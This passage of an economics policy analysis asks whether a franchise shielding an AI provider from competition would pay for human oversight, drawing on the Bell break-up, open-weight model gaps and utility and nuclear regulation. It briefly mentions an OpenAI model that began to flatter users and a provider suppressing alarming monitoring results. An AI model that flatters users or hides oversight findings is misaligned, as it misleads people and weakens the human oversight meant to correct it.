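Bell's history matches the $10 example only in part. In 1974 AT&T still had about 85% of the long-distance market, so rivals had not yet taken many of the customers who supported local service. A lawsuit over Bell's efforts to keep those rivals out ended the arrangement. A company that pays for its public duties by keeping rivals out has a strong reason to do so, and if no law clearly permits this, the courts may stop it before competitors have taken the revenue.

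### What happened to research

The break-up separated Bell Laboratories from the local companies, whose licence fees had paid for much of its research. On the day the break-up took effect, the New York Times warned that the laboratory might have less funding and turn to short-term product development.

Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated how many patents Bell would have filed if it had not been broken up. They used a weighted average of other companies with large laboratories, choosing the weights that most closely matched Bell's patent counts up to 1981. The weights were 49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% General Electric. Compared with this average, Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year, a fall of 24%.

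Most of the loss seems to have been in less important work. Watzinger and Schnitzer called a patent impactful if later patents cited it more often than 90% of patents from the same field and year. Before the break-up, Bell filed about 42 impactful patents a year. Afterward, its successors filed about 16 more a year than expected from a similar comparison group.

The estimate for a single company is less reliable than it appears, because the government dropped its case against IBM on the day AT&T settled. If that freed IBM to file more patents, the comparison would exaggerate Bell's decline.

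AT&T kept paying for research after the break-up. An article in Fortune, quoted by Watzinger and Schnitzer, put its research and development budget at about $2 billion a year at the break-up and $2.7 billion in 1988. It also reported that about 10% of the laboratory's budget went to basic research. That share had been no more than about a seventh in 1976, so it may have fallen, but basic research clearly survived. Work at the laboratory between 1982 and 1990 led to four Nobel Prizes. The prizes are weaker evidence than they appear, because the period begins two years before the break-up took effect and the old licence fee would have paid for some of that work.

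Elsewhere in the industry, invention increased. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared the technologies in which Bell had held at least five patents with closely related ones in which it had not. Patenting in the two groups followed the same trend until 1982. From then until 1990, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's technologies than the comparison predicted, or about 1,065 extra a year. The margin of error for the 19% estimate runs from 7% to 31%. Companies that already held patents produced 63% of the increase, and newcomers produced the rest.

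The simplest explanation is that these companies could finally sell what they invented. Bell bought 92% of its telecommunications equipment from Western Electric in 1982, but only 58% in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone and telegraph apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. Inventors also tried a wider range of approaches and built less on Bell's patents.

Research spending by telecommunications companies outside Bell also rose, from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983, which suggests that the rise in patents didn't come only from companies becoming keener to protect their ideas. Nor do the software patents and new rules for data services that arrived in the 1980s explain the whole increase, which was still 16% after Watzinger and Schnitzer left out software and data patents. They found a similar rise, of 15%, in oil technology after the government broke up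 Standard Oil in 1911.

The monopoly also suppressed some of its own inventions. Clarence Hickman built an answering machine at Bell Laboratories in 1934, and AT&T kept it secret because it feared that customers would make fewer calls if they might be recorded. A protected AI provider might likewise suppress a monitoring tool whose results alarmed customers.

So opening the market led Bell to patent somewhat less and the country as a whole to patent much more. Competition is unlikely to increase human oversight of AI in the same way. Bell's rivals invented because they could sell the results, but a company that enters the AI market gains little from protecting people who are not its customers. If competition made one provider dismiss its reviewers, others would have no similar reason to hire them.

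### Whether AI would stay closed without a law

A franchise would be less necessary if frontier AI were going to end up with one provider anyway. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, Narechania (2022) argued that some machine-learning products may be natural monopolies, especially where development and tuning are expensive and network effects are strong. A model's average cost per answer falls as it gains users, who also supply data that can improve the product and attract more users. The first company to enter a market would collect the most relevant data before anyone else.

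In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) also found economies of scale that might eventually concentrate the market, but competition had become much stronger since their first version in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and xAI had gone from its founding to third place in 17 months. Users comparing anonymous answers from the two leading models would be expected to prefer the top one only 55% of the time. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. In such a market, the provider in the $10 example would have almost nothing left over for oversight.

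Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the idea outright. They argue, among other things, that training costs little compared with the size of the market it opens. They use rough figures for OpenAI in 2025: perhaps $1 billion to train GPT-5, about $5 billion a year to run its models, and more than $13 billion in revenue.

Those figures do not quite support their title. One company that trained a model and served everyone would spend $6 billion. Two companies that each trained a model and split the customers would spend $7 billion between them, or 17% more. One company is still cheaper, which meets the definition of a natural monopoly. But the two water companies in the earlier example cost 50% more than one, so the case for a single supplier is much weaker here. Goldstein and Salib also point out that a company may run out of capacity, in which case a second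 company could expand as cheaply as the first.

Their more important argument is about what they call fast-following. Training a model that would have been the best in the world six months earlier costs far less than training the best one now. OpenAI put the cost of GPT-4, released in 2023, at over $100 million. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better model for just over $5 million. That sum excludes earlier research, though Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure does too.

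They give two reasons why following the leader should stay cheap. Better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of ability about every eight months, and ability rises slowly with computing power. If a model's error rate is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have an error rate only 12% higher. That difference could still matter to customers if it decided whether the model finished a long task.

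How large an oversight charge the leader could carry without a franchise depends on how much it costs a rival to follow it. On Goldstein and Salib's figures, one company could serve the whole market for $6 billion, or $60 million for each 1% of the market. The table shows what a rival would spend to serve 40% of it, assuming that both companies' models cost the same to run.

| How the rival gets its model | Training cost | Cost for each 1% of the market | Compared with the leader |
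|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the full price | $1 billion | $75 million | 25% higher |
| Waits three months for better methods | $770 million | $69 million | 15% higher |
| Trains for a tenth of the price | $100 million | $52.5 million | 12.5% lower |
| Downloads a free one | Nothing | $50 million | 17% lower |

The leader could add up to 15% for oversight before the rival that waited three months could undercut it. The reviewers at the invented AI provider added only 5%. If the rival could train for a tenth of the price, or for nothing, the leader would lose its cost advantage and have to rely on having the better model.

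Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data will protect the leader. Too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models began to flatter people. Companies now improve their models mainly by setting them hard problems in virtual environments and reinforcing the reasoning that leads to correct answers. This requires good engineers more than many users. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could matter again if models had to learn physical trades, for instance by guiding people over video.

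The argument about user data is convincing, but it leaves out another way a lead could grow. AI does a rising share of the work of building AI, so a company with the best private model might build the next one sooner. If this effect were strong, followers should be falling further behind.

Goldstein and Salib's remaining argument is that no single company is likely to serve everyone, because AI products differ. Some people like Claude's manner better than ChatGPT's, and one model may write better code while another is better at mathematics. These differences could also help fund oversight, because customers who prefer a particular model will pay more to keep it. In the $10 example, stronger preferences would raise M, and if M were high enough, a provider could pay for oversight even with rivals in the market.

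Strong competition could leave AI companies little to spend on oversight, even with very high revenue. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep 1% as profit. If one company spent 1% of its revenue on oversight while the others spent nothing, it would have no profit left.

### How close the free models are

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with powerful enough computers can download and run the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models trail the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the company that made them. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index of ability.

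On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, a gap of about three months. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

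The leaders show little sign of pulling away. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. However, Raschka counts only models that the public can use. The companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a lead from automated research would appear in their unreleased models first.

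Kimi is also cheap. Moonshot charges $10 for a million output tokens, the word fragments AI companies bill by (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Other companies can run the same weights and charge even less.

Judging by these prices, a leading provider could probably afford oversight staff. If Anthropic added 5% to its price for Opus, a million tokens would cost $21 instead of $20. Customers who already pay twice Kimi's price would probably not leave over another dollar. The comparison is rough, because one model may use more tokens than another for the same job, and some customers may avoid a Chinese model for reasons other than quality.

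Delaying releases would do more damage. If a provider held back a new model for three months while evaluators tested it, an open-weight model of about the same ability could appear before the tests ended. The provider would then have to sell the model it had paid to train against a free one. A protected monopoly can afford to wait only if the law also stops its customers from using models that anyone can download.

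### What the law would have to forbid

A downloadable foreign model is hard to bring under a franchise because there may be no seller to regulate. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, need not have an office, a customer or a bank account in the country where someone runs the model. A commission cannot add an oversight charge to a free download or recall the copies people already have. Moonshot could not oversee those copies either, because they run on other people's computers, where it cannot see what they do or stop them.

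A law that protected a single provider would have to close several routes.

| Way round the franchise | What the law would have to forbid | Where the law could be enforced |
|---|---|---|
| A domestic company sells its own model | Selling access without a franchise | At the company |
| A foreign company sells access online | Buying that access | At payment and network companies |
| A cloud company runs downloaded weights for its customers | Offering those models as a service | At the cloud company |
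| A business or a private person runs the weights | Possessing or using them | At large businesses, through audits |
| A foreign business uses the model and exports its work | Importing the work | Almost nowhere |

The ban on domestic sellers would be the easiest to enforce, but it would mean closing or merging companies that now compete, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It would also have to stop domestic developers from publishing their models' weights, as Amazon published Ergo's. In the United States, that restriction would probably be challenged on free-speech grounds.

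A regulator could best control the use of downloaded models through cloud companies. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte of memory if each weight needs one byte, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most customers would have to rent machines to run it, and the regulator could inspect the companies that rent them out. The regulator would have to recognise the model even after someone had altered and renamed it.

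Foreign competition could undermine even a strict ban. If a domestic software company had to pay for overseen AI, a competitor abroad could use Kimi and sell cheaper programs to the same customers. No inspector could tell from a finished program which model had written it.

Keeping rivals out would also get harder each year. Suppose the law reserved all models above a fixed level of ability for the franchise, and reaching that level cost $1 billion when the law took effect. If the cost halved every eight months, it would be $125 million after two years and about $44 million after three. Many more companies and governments could then afford to build such a model. If the law instead covered only the newest models and raised the threshold each year, it would keep fewer developers out, but customers could legally switch to a free model a few months older.

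The funding could survive some evasion of the ban. If 10% of use escaped it, the $1 charge would rise only to $1.11. The oversight might suffer more, because the people who took the trouble to run a forbidden model in private would probably include those with the most reason to avoid being watched.

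## Whether protected utilities spend more on reliability and safety

A law that kept rivals out would let an AI provider charge its customers for human oversight, but the provider might still spend the money on something else. Telephone and electricity companies had a similar choice about whether to spend on reliability and safety. From the 1980s, many American states opened their markets or changed how they set prices, while others kept the old arrangement. Economists have used these differences to test whether protected companies spent more on safety and whether the spending worked.

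### What a monopoly will pay for quality

Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, argued that a monopoly listens to the wrong customer when it decides how good its product should be. Let P(x, q) be the price at which the company can sell x units of quality q, and C(x, q) the cost of producing them. Its profit is

x · P(x, q) − C(x, q)

so it improves quality until

x · P_q = C_q

C_q is the cost of a small improvement, and P_q is how much more the customer closest to giving up the service would pay for it. The right test for customers as a whole would add up how much more each would pay for it.

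Suppose a power company has 100 customers and could prevent one outage a year for $400. The customer closest to leaving would pay $3 a year for this, and the average customer would pay $6. The company can raise its price by only $3 without losing anyone, which brings in $300, so it lets the outage happen even though preventing it is worth $600 to the customers. If the customer closest to leaving cared more about outages than the others did, the company could spend too much on preventing them.

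With AI oversight, the larger problem is that many of the people at risk are not customers, and neither the marginal customer nor the average one would pay much to protect them.

Spence thought rate-of-return regulation could help when improving quality requires capital. If a power company can prevent an outage with $5,000 of standby equipment, and its allowed return is two percentage points above its cost of capital, buying the equipment gains shareholders $100 in the first year. The company therefore has a reason to buy it regardless of how much its marginal customer values reliability. If it had to hire a repair worker instead, it would recover the wages but earn no profit on them. Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* gives tree trimming as an example of work on which utilities earn no profit, although branches falling on power lines are a common cause of outages.

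Rate-of-return regulation can also lower quality. Besanko, Donnenfeld and White (1988), in *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm*, considered a monopoly that sells a basic and a better version of its product. Such a company makes the basic version worse than it should be, so that customers who care about quality will pay extra for the better one. Rate-of-return regulation raises the quality of both versions if the better one is capital-intensive, but lowers the quality of both if the basic one is capital-intensive. A minimum standard raises the quality of the basic version and leaves the better version unchanged.

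An AI provider that relied on human review would probably fall into the unfavourable case. Its basic product would be unchecked answers from a data centre, which need a lot of capital and few people. Having people check the answers would make the product better, but most of the extra cost would be wages. The model applies only loosely, because it deals with quality that customers can see and choose, and many customers could not tell whether anyone had checked an answer.

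Even when regulation raises quality, it may raise it too far. *Rate of Return Regulation and Product Variety* (Besanko, 1988) finds that, under plausible assumptions about technology, regulation raises quality and gives some customers better quality than is worth its cost, though customers as a group still gain.

Economists disagree about much of this theory. Noam's *The Quality of Regulation in Regulating Quality* lists studies that reached opposite conclusions on whether a monopoly offers lower quality than competitors would, and on whether price control raises or lowers quality. Nearly all of these studies treat quality as a single quantity, but a telephone company can make calls clearer while taking longer to repair broken lines. An AI provider could likewise answer security alerts faster while checking less code.

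### Pollution controls at power stations

Coal-fired power stations provide a good test of whether protected companies prefer to spend on equipment. A 1990 law capped the total sulphur that American power stations could emit and let them trade permits. A station could buy permits, switch to low-sulphur coal or install a scrubber, which removes sulphur from exhaust gas. Scrubbers cost around $400 per kilowatt of capacity, or about $200 million for a 500-megawatt unit. If the allowed return were two percentage points above the cost of capital, that scrubber would give shareholders a surplus of $4 million in its first year. Shareholders would gain little from cheaper coal, because many commissions passed changes in fuel costs on to customers.

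Cicala (2014), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, followed 384 generating units that had burned high-sulphur coal without a scrubber. After some states opened their markets, utilities sold 197 of these units or transferred them to unregulated affiliates, and commissions no longer guaranteed their costs. Cicala compared each of the 197 with up to ten of the nearest other units that were within 200 miles and used the same type of coal.

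The units in competitive markets were 7 percentage points less likely to have a scrubber and 10 points more likely to have switched to low-sulphur coal. Only 3 of them installed a scrubber in the first six years. More did so later, but by 2009 the units in competitive markets were still about half as likely as the comparison units to have one.

This is better evidence of a preference for equipment than the power-plant studies of the 1970s, because Cicala could compare how similar neighbouring plants responded to the same law. The comparison is imperfect, because some of the neighbours belonged to cities or cooperatives, which state commissions do not regulate. All the plants also traded in one permit market, so the choices of one group could affect the other. Few plants in the South-East had a suitable neighbour, so the result is weak evidence about plants there.

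Fowlie (2010), in *Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement*, found a similar pattern in a trading programme for nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. Plants in markets opened to competition were less likely than regulated or publicly owned plants to choose capital-intensive pollution controls. Fowlie used a statistical model of how plant managers weigh the costs of different controls. The model depends on assumptions about how managers' preferences vary, but Cicala reached much the same conclusion without them.

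Publicly owned plants have no shareholders to profit from a larger rate base, so the Averch-Johnson effect cannot be the whole explanation. They may have bought expensive equipment because they could borrow cheaply and were sure of recovering the cost. An AI provider with a franchise would also be sure of recovering its costs.

Protected companies therefore spent more on pollution equipment, but this did not necessarily make the country's air cleaner. A utility that installed a scrubber could sell its spare permits to another plant, which could then emit more. The cap set total emissions, so the equipment affected only where the pollution came from, which still mattered locally. Fowlie found that differences in how states regulated electricity led to a larger share of the permitted nitrogen oxides coming from states with worse air problems.

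### Nuclear plants after their sale

Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI oversight, because an accident could harm many people who have no dealings with the company. Through 1998, regulated utilities owned all of America's reactors. Between 1999 and 2007, 48 of the 103 reactors passed to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

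Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, used forty years of monthly data for every American reactor to compare changes in electricity output at the sold reactors with changes at the others. After a sale, output rose by about 10 percentage points of a reactor's capacity, mainly because reactors spent less time out of service.

The sold reactors had performed worse than the others in the 1990s, so part of the gain might have come without a sale. Seven of the ten reactors that shut down for a year or more between 1996 and 1998 were later sold, and their previous owners may already have fixed the faults. But Davis and Wolfram got similar results when they left out the reactors with these long shutdowns. Karney (2019) also confirmed the gain in output in *Electricity Market Deregulation*, using more years of data.

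The new owners seem to have achieved this without hiring more people. In a 2011 draft, Davis and Wolfram compare staffing before the sales with staffing in 2001 and 2002. Average employment fell by 18% at six sold plants and by about 6.5% at 24 plants that utilities kept. Six plants are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference suggests that protected utilities kept more staff while their reactors ran less reliably.

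*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) again compared changes at sold and unsold reactors, this time in safety. The measures included fires, workers' radiation exposure, serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator, and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. All of them fell at the sold reactors relative to the unsold ones, even though the sold reactors were running more. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

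Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined this kind of evidence and corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods. The effect on initiating events became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. Lei and Tsai's objection weakens the claim that competition made reactors safer, but neither side found that safety got worse.

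Unplanned shutdowns are also an imperfect measure. An owner that put off a precautionary repair might have fewer unplanned shutdowns for a while and look safer than it was. Hausman's other measures are less open to this problem, and a company would find it hard to hide a fire or influence the regulator's enforcement decisions.

Performance probably improved because owners now paid for their own failures. When a utility's reactor stopped, the company ran more expensive plants instead, and the commission usually let it charge customers for the difference. The sales moved this cost to shareholders, as Picker (2011) explains in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*. A typical plant earned about $120,000 in profit per hour of operation, so a month's shutdown would cost its owner about $86 million. This gives owners good reason to maintain their equipment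 and avoid incidents that would lead a regulator to close the plant.

A protected company can have the same incentive if its commission pays it by results. From 1988, California paid PG&E, the utility that owned the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, a fixed price for each unit of electricity the plant produced, and the plant's output rose substantially. By the end of 1990, incentive schemes covered sixty reactors in sixteen states, but according to Davis and Wolfram, studies from the time found mixed success in raising output.

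Hausman says the favourable result depends on a strict safety regulator with the power to shut down a dangerous plant. The law limits an owner's liability for a catastrophe, so the threat of lost profit is not enough without such a regulator. An owner also has less reason to make repairs when its plant is about to close. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so Hausman has to assume that this risk rises and falls with smaller incidents.

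For AI, the nuclear evidence counts against the claim that only a company sheltered from competition can afford to be careful. Owners exposed to competition did at least as well as protected ones, apparently with fewer staff. But every reactor, sold or unsold, had to satisfy the same safety regulator, so no owner could win customers by ignoring the safety rules, the way the rival in the $10 example does. Competition seems to have been harmless or beneficial where a minimum safety standard was enforced, but the sales cannot show what would have happened without one.

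### Price caps and the quality of service

Regulators can keep a monopoly and still change its incentives. Under a price cap, the regulator sets in advance how prices may change and lets the company keep any cost savings. The company then has less reason to favor spending on equipment over staff, but more reason to cut anything its customers will tolerate losing.

Weisman (2002), in *Price Regulation and Quality*, shows how the level of the cap affects this decision. The company improves its service until

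extra sales × (price − cost of supplying one more unit) = cost of the improvement

Suppose a company could sell 100 more units a year by improving its service. Each unit costs $8 to supply, and the improvement costs $150 a year. With a price cap of $10, the extra sales bring in $200 more than they cost to supply, so the company makes the improvement. With a cap of $9, they bring in only $100 more, so it does not. If the improvement protects outsiders and attracts no sales, the company will not make it, whatever the cap.

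A protected utility may take more care if it also sells in a competitive market where a bad reputation would hurt it. Weisman's example is a local telephone monopoly that also offers long-distance service. An AI provider with a franchise at home might similarly worry about losing customers abroad, but only over failures those customers cared about.

American telephone companies provide the best evidence on price caps, because states moved away from rate-of-return regulation at different times. *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) covers price caps and plans that made companies share profits with customers, using data from 1991 to 2002. Under these schemes, companies installed new lines faster, and customers reported fewer faults and were more satisfied. But companies also missed more installation appointments and took longer to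 fix reported faults. *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality* (Sappington, 2003) reviewed earlier studies and also found that some aspects of service improved while others got worse.

These results are associations. Competition in the telephone business was growing during the same years, and states that adopted price caps may have differed in other ways from those that did not. Still, the results do not support a general fear that service collapses once a company can profit from cutting costs.

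Noam found a mixed pattern after the Bell System's break-up in 1984. The table compares later figures with figures from about 1985, or from another date where it gives one.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Companies meeting the federal dial-tone standard | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| Companies meeting targets for sound transmission | 90% | 94.3% |
| Home customers' orders completed on time | 98% | about 97% |
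| Missed home visits, New York Telephone (from 1984) | 10% | 15% |

Measures that depend mainly on equipment improved, while those that depend on workers arriving on time got worse, although missed visits later became somewhat less common again. The telephone companies had lost their old owner but kept their local monopolies, so the figures reflect how the companies ran their service more than the effect of rivals. The pattern is not exact, since Ai and colleagues found that installation, which also depends on workers, became faster.

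Service had not been consistently good under the old system either. In the late 1960s, when Bell had its monopoly and recovered its costs from customers, telephone service in New York City deteriorated badly. Noam blames cautious demand forecasts, poor maintenance and a shortage of skilled workers. Bell had not hired and trained enough people, even though its income was protected.

New York's regulator responded by measuring the service. It raised its telephone staff from 25 to 95 and in 1972 introduced standards for service, such as the number of fault reports and the wait for a dial tone. If an exchange performed badly for three months in a row, its customers could get back up to 20% of their bills, at the expense of the company's profits. The company paid back only about $200,000 in 1972 and nothing from then until Noam's study, although the regulator tightened the standards twice. Complaints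 fell well below their earlier peak. Without a comparison to a similar city that had no such scheme, nobody can say how much of this recovery the standards caused, but a company that expected to pay refunds would have had a reason to improve.

*Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 electricity distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean from 2003 to 2019. After regulators tied money to the quality of service, the average customer's time without power fell by 40% and the number of outages by 45%. Regulators may introduce such rules where service is especially poor and bound to improve anyway. Weiss and colleagues used statistical methods to allow for this, and if those methods worked, the rules had a large effect.

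Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (2009) reports that the reliability of Ontario's electricity supply declined over ten years of incentive regulation, which rewards utilities for lowering costs. One province's record is not enough to separate the effect of regulation from that of weather or ageing equipment.

Weisman shows that taking a share of a company's revenue when it misses a standard can discourage it from improving service. Suppose spending $100 on better service would bring in $105, but the company expects to miss the standard anyway and lose 10% of its revenue. It would keep only $94.50 of the $105, less than it spent, so it would do better to leave the service as it is. If the penalty were 10% of profit instead, the company would keep $4.50 of the $5 gain, so the improvement would still be profitable.

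Weisman prefers a third method, in which the regulator tells customers whether the company has met the standard, because this does not weaken the incentive to control costs. Such disclosure would do little for AI oversight, because a monopoly's customers can't switch to a competitor, and those who mainly want a capable model might not mind if the company has a poor record of protecting people who aren't its customers.

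### Research after electricity markets opened

Some of the best evidence for protecting utilities from competition comes from their research spending. Like spending on human oversight, it goes largely to wages, and a company can cut it for years before customers notice. *Powering Progress* (Sanyal and Cohen, 2009) linked a sharp fall in research spending by American electricity utilities in the 1990s to the opening of their markets. Utilities were cutting back even before competition arrived, presumably because they expected to soon be unable to pass the cost on to customers.

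The study measures utilities' spending, not their discoveries. The Bell break-up showed that a protected company's research can shrink while the industry as a whole invents more. Cheap natural gas in the 1990s also made new ways of generating electricity less urgent.

Utilities spent years paying for work that earned them little or no return, as Bell did through its licence fee. Guaranteed cost recovery can apparently be enough to keep skilled people employed when managers value their work. Managers of an AI company might likewise value safety research, especially if it also improved the product. They would have less reason to value a reviewer whose main effect was to delay a release.

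### Where protection is most likely to help

Like the utilities that installed scrubbers, an AI provider with a franchise would probably need little persuasion to buy monitoring equipment. Human review is more like repair visits and tree trimming, which earn a utility no return. A commission that wanted more human review would have to set a standard for it, as New York did for telephone service.

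A standard works only if the regulator can check the result. Cicala's study found that plants that moved into competitive markets cut the price they paid for coal by 12%, which suggests that they had been overpaying when customers bore the cost. The price that plants paid for natural gas hardly changed. Gas is much the same everywhere and has a public market price, so a commission could tell when a utility paid too much. Overpaying for coal was harder to detect because coal varies in quality and companies buy it through confidential contracts.

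Human review of AI is more like coal. A commission could easily count reviewers and hours, but a provider could meet targets for both with people who approve everything. The commission could measure the work itself by hiding known faults in what the reviewers check and counting how many they find. If they caught 900 of 1,000, it would know they missed about a tenth of faults of that kind. It could also record how often staff answered a security alert within the 30 minutes that OpenAI's tools allow. But it still wouldn't know how well the provider could prevent a disaster unlike anything it had thought to test, the same gap Hausman found in the nuclear data.

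The nuclear sales suggest another approach, which is to make failures expensive for the owner. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic would lose about $180 million in sales for each day a regulator halted its service. A team of 150 engineers might cost $150 million a year, so it could pay for itself by preventing one day's shutdown a year, even without a charge on customers.

A utility franchise could weaken this incentive. If the commission let the provider raise its prices after a shutdown to make up for the lost sales, customers would bear the loss, just as they paid for replacement power when a utility's reactor stood idle. To preserve the incentive, the commission would have to leave the loss with shareholders, and the company would have to believe that the commission would do so.

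## How protected money misses its purpose

A commission can approve a safety budget, and customers can pay for it, without anyone becoming safer. Since the late 1990s, American gas and electricity companies have spent safety money on other things, bought expensive measures where cheap ones would have worked, let projects run billions of dollars over budget, and won over the officials who should have objected.

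### Safety money spent elsewhere

California lets a utility move approved money from one job to another, because the plans behind a rate case are at least two years old by the time the work is due. In the *Safety-Related Spending Accountability Report for Pacific Gas and Electric* (2016), staff at the CPUC, the state regulator, note that unspent money can add to shareholders' profit in the short term, but that underspending on capital lowers profit later.

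On 9 September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline burst in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. A consulting firm, Overland, then audited PG&E's gas transmission business for the commission's safety division, comparing what the company spent with what the commission had approved. PG&E answered with its own expert, Matthew O'Loughlin. The table gives both sides' figures as reported in *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (2012), by the audit's manager.

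| Measure | Auditor | PG&E's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Operating spending against the approved amount, 1997–2010 | $40 million under | $19 million over |
| Capital spending against the approved amount, 1997–2010 | $117 million under | $262 million over |
| Revenue beyond what PG&E needed to earn its allowed return, 1999–2010 | $435 million | $479.5 million |
| Average return on equity, 1999–2010 | 14.3% | 14.6% |

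The two sides disagreed mainly about how much the commission had approved in certain years. O'Loughlin also included the $22 million PG&E spent responding to the explosion in its operating spending. Both sides agreed that the business had been very profitable compared with the return on equity of about 11% that the commission had allowed.

Skipped work explains less of this profit than the totals suggest. Harpster traces $244 million of the $435 million to revenue above what the commission had planned for. On the audit's figures, PG&E underspent by about 4% on operations and 7% on capital. It could still easily have paid for the missing work out of the $435 million.

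It is also not clear that the shortfall caused the explosion. The federal accident report, the NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), attributes it to a bad weld from 1956 and an inspection programme that failed to find it. Regulators had exempted older pipelines from a pressure test that would probably have revealed the fault. The Independent Review Panel (2011), which reported to the commission, found that in recent years PG&E had generally spent at least as much capital as it requested. But it had too few qualified engineers, which limited how much of its network it could assess, and staff skipped required meetings on materials and design because other work seemed more urgent. A company that earns a return on pipes but not on engineers might well become understaffed in this way.

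In April 2015, to try to fix the problem, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) ordered PG&E's shareholders to pay $1.6 billion. According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations*, $850 million of that was for pipeline safety work, most of it capital that PG&E could not add to its rate base. Another $400 million went back to customers and $300 million to the state.

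The commission's staff also began publishing comparisons of approved and actual safety spending. The first, in 2016, covered $8.06 billion approved for 2014 and 2015. PG&E spent 3% less than that, after staff excluded costs the company could later recover from customers. Some shortfalls were much larger. The commission had called mapping local gas pipes a priority, but PG&E spent less than half of the approved amount on it in both years.

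Nine years later, the staff were still finding large gaps between approved and actual spending. In 2024 PG&E spent 15% more overall than the commission had approved, according to the CPUC's *2024 Pacific Gas and Electric Company Risk Spending Accountability Report Review* (2025). But it underspent its operating budgets for gas by $314 million, or more than a quarter, and overspent its capital budget for its local electricity network by 35%. It spent $4.9 million of the $46.9 million approved for replacing worn-out power lines outside the areas of highest fire risk. PG&E said it had moved the money to more urgent work, but gave no figures when the staff asked how much had gone to each job.

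The freedom to move money can also help safety. In the same year, PG&E spent $22 million on equipment that keeps gas pressure from rising too high, although the commission had refused to fund it. A ban on all transfers would have stopped that work too. The reports have only made diversion easier to see. Ava Community Energy, a public electricity supplier in PG&E's territory, complains in *Evaluating the Drivers of PGE Electricity Rate Growth* (2026) that the commission still does not regularly audit whether PG&E spends money as authorised.

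### Burying power lines

PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 with $30 billion in wildfire liabilities. It now plans to bury 10,000 miles of power lines so that branches cannot strike them and start fires. Since 2021 it has also used a much cheaper method called fast-trip settings, which make existing equipment cut the power more quickly when something touches a line.

In *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025) estimated how well each method works. They trained a computer model on the fires PG&E's lines started from 2015 to 2019 and used it to compare lines with similar risks but different protection.

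| Measure | Reduction in fires started on high-risk days | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-trip settings | 82% (margin of error 67–90%) | More power cuts |
| Clearing vegetation within 12 feet | 48% (3–73%) | Work that crews must repeat as trees regrow |
| Burying the line | 100% (assumed) | $4.3 million a mile in 2020, with a forecast of $2.8 million for 2026 |

Warner and colleagues then compared each method's cost per building saved. Fast-trip settings were much cheaper than burying lines or clearing trees, even when the comparison included what power cuts cost customers.

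Their figures also give a rough cost for each fire prevented. PG&E's lines in high-risk areas start about one fire a year for every 100 miles, and most of these fires stay small. Burying 100 miles at $2.8 million a mile costs $280 million. If the buried lines last 40 years and prevent 40 fires, the cost is $7 million per fire. But if fast-trip settings already stop 82% of those fires, burying the lines prevents only about seven more, at roughly $39 million each. This estimate leaves out interest, savings on tree work and the growing risk from climate change.

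At $2.8 million a mile, the full plan would add $28 billion to PG&E's rate base. If the allowed return were two percentage points above the cost of capital, shareholders would gain up to $560 million a year from the plan. Changing the settings on equipment PG&E already owns earns them almost nothing.

The capital bias did not keep PG&E from adopting a cheap method, fast-trip settings, which produced about 80% of the reduction in fires in 2022 and 2023. After $30 billion in liabilities, the company had good reason to try anything that worked. The danger is that customers will also pay for the expensive method in places where little risk remains.

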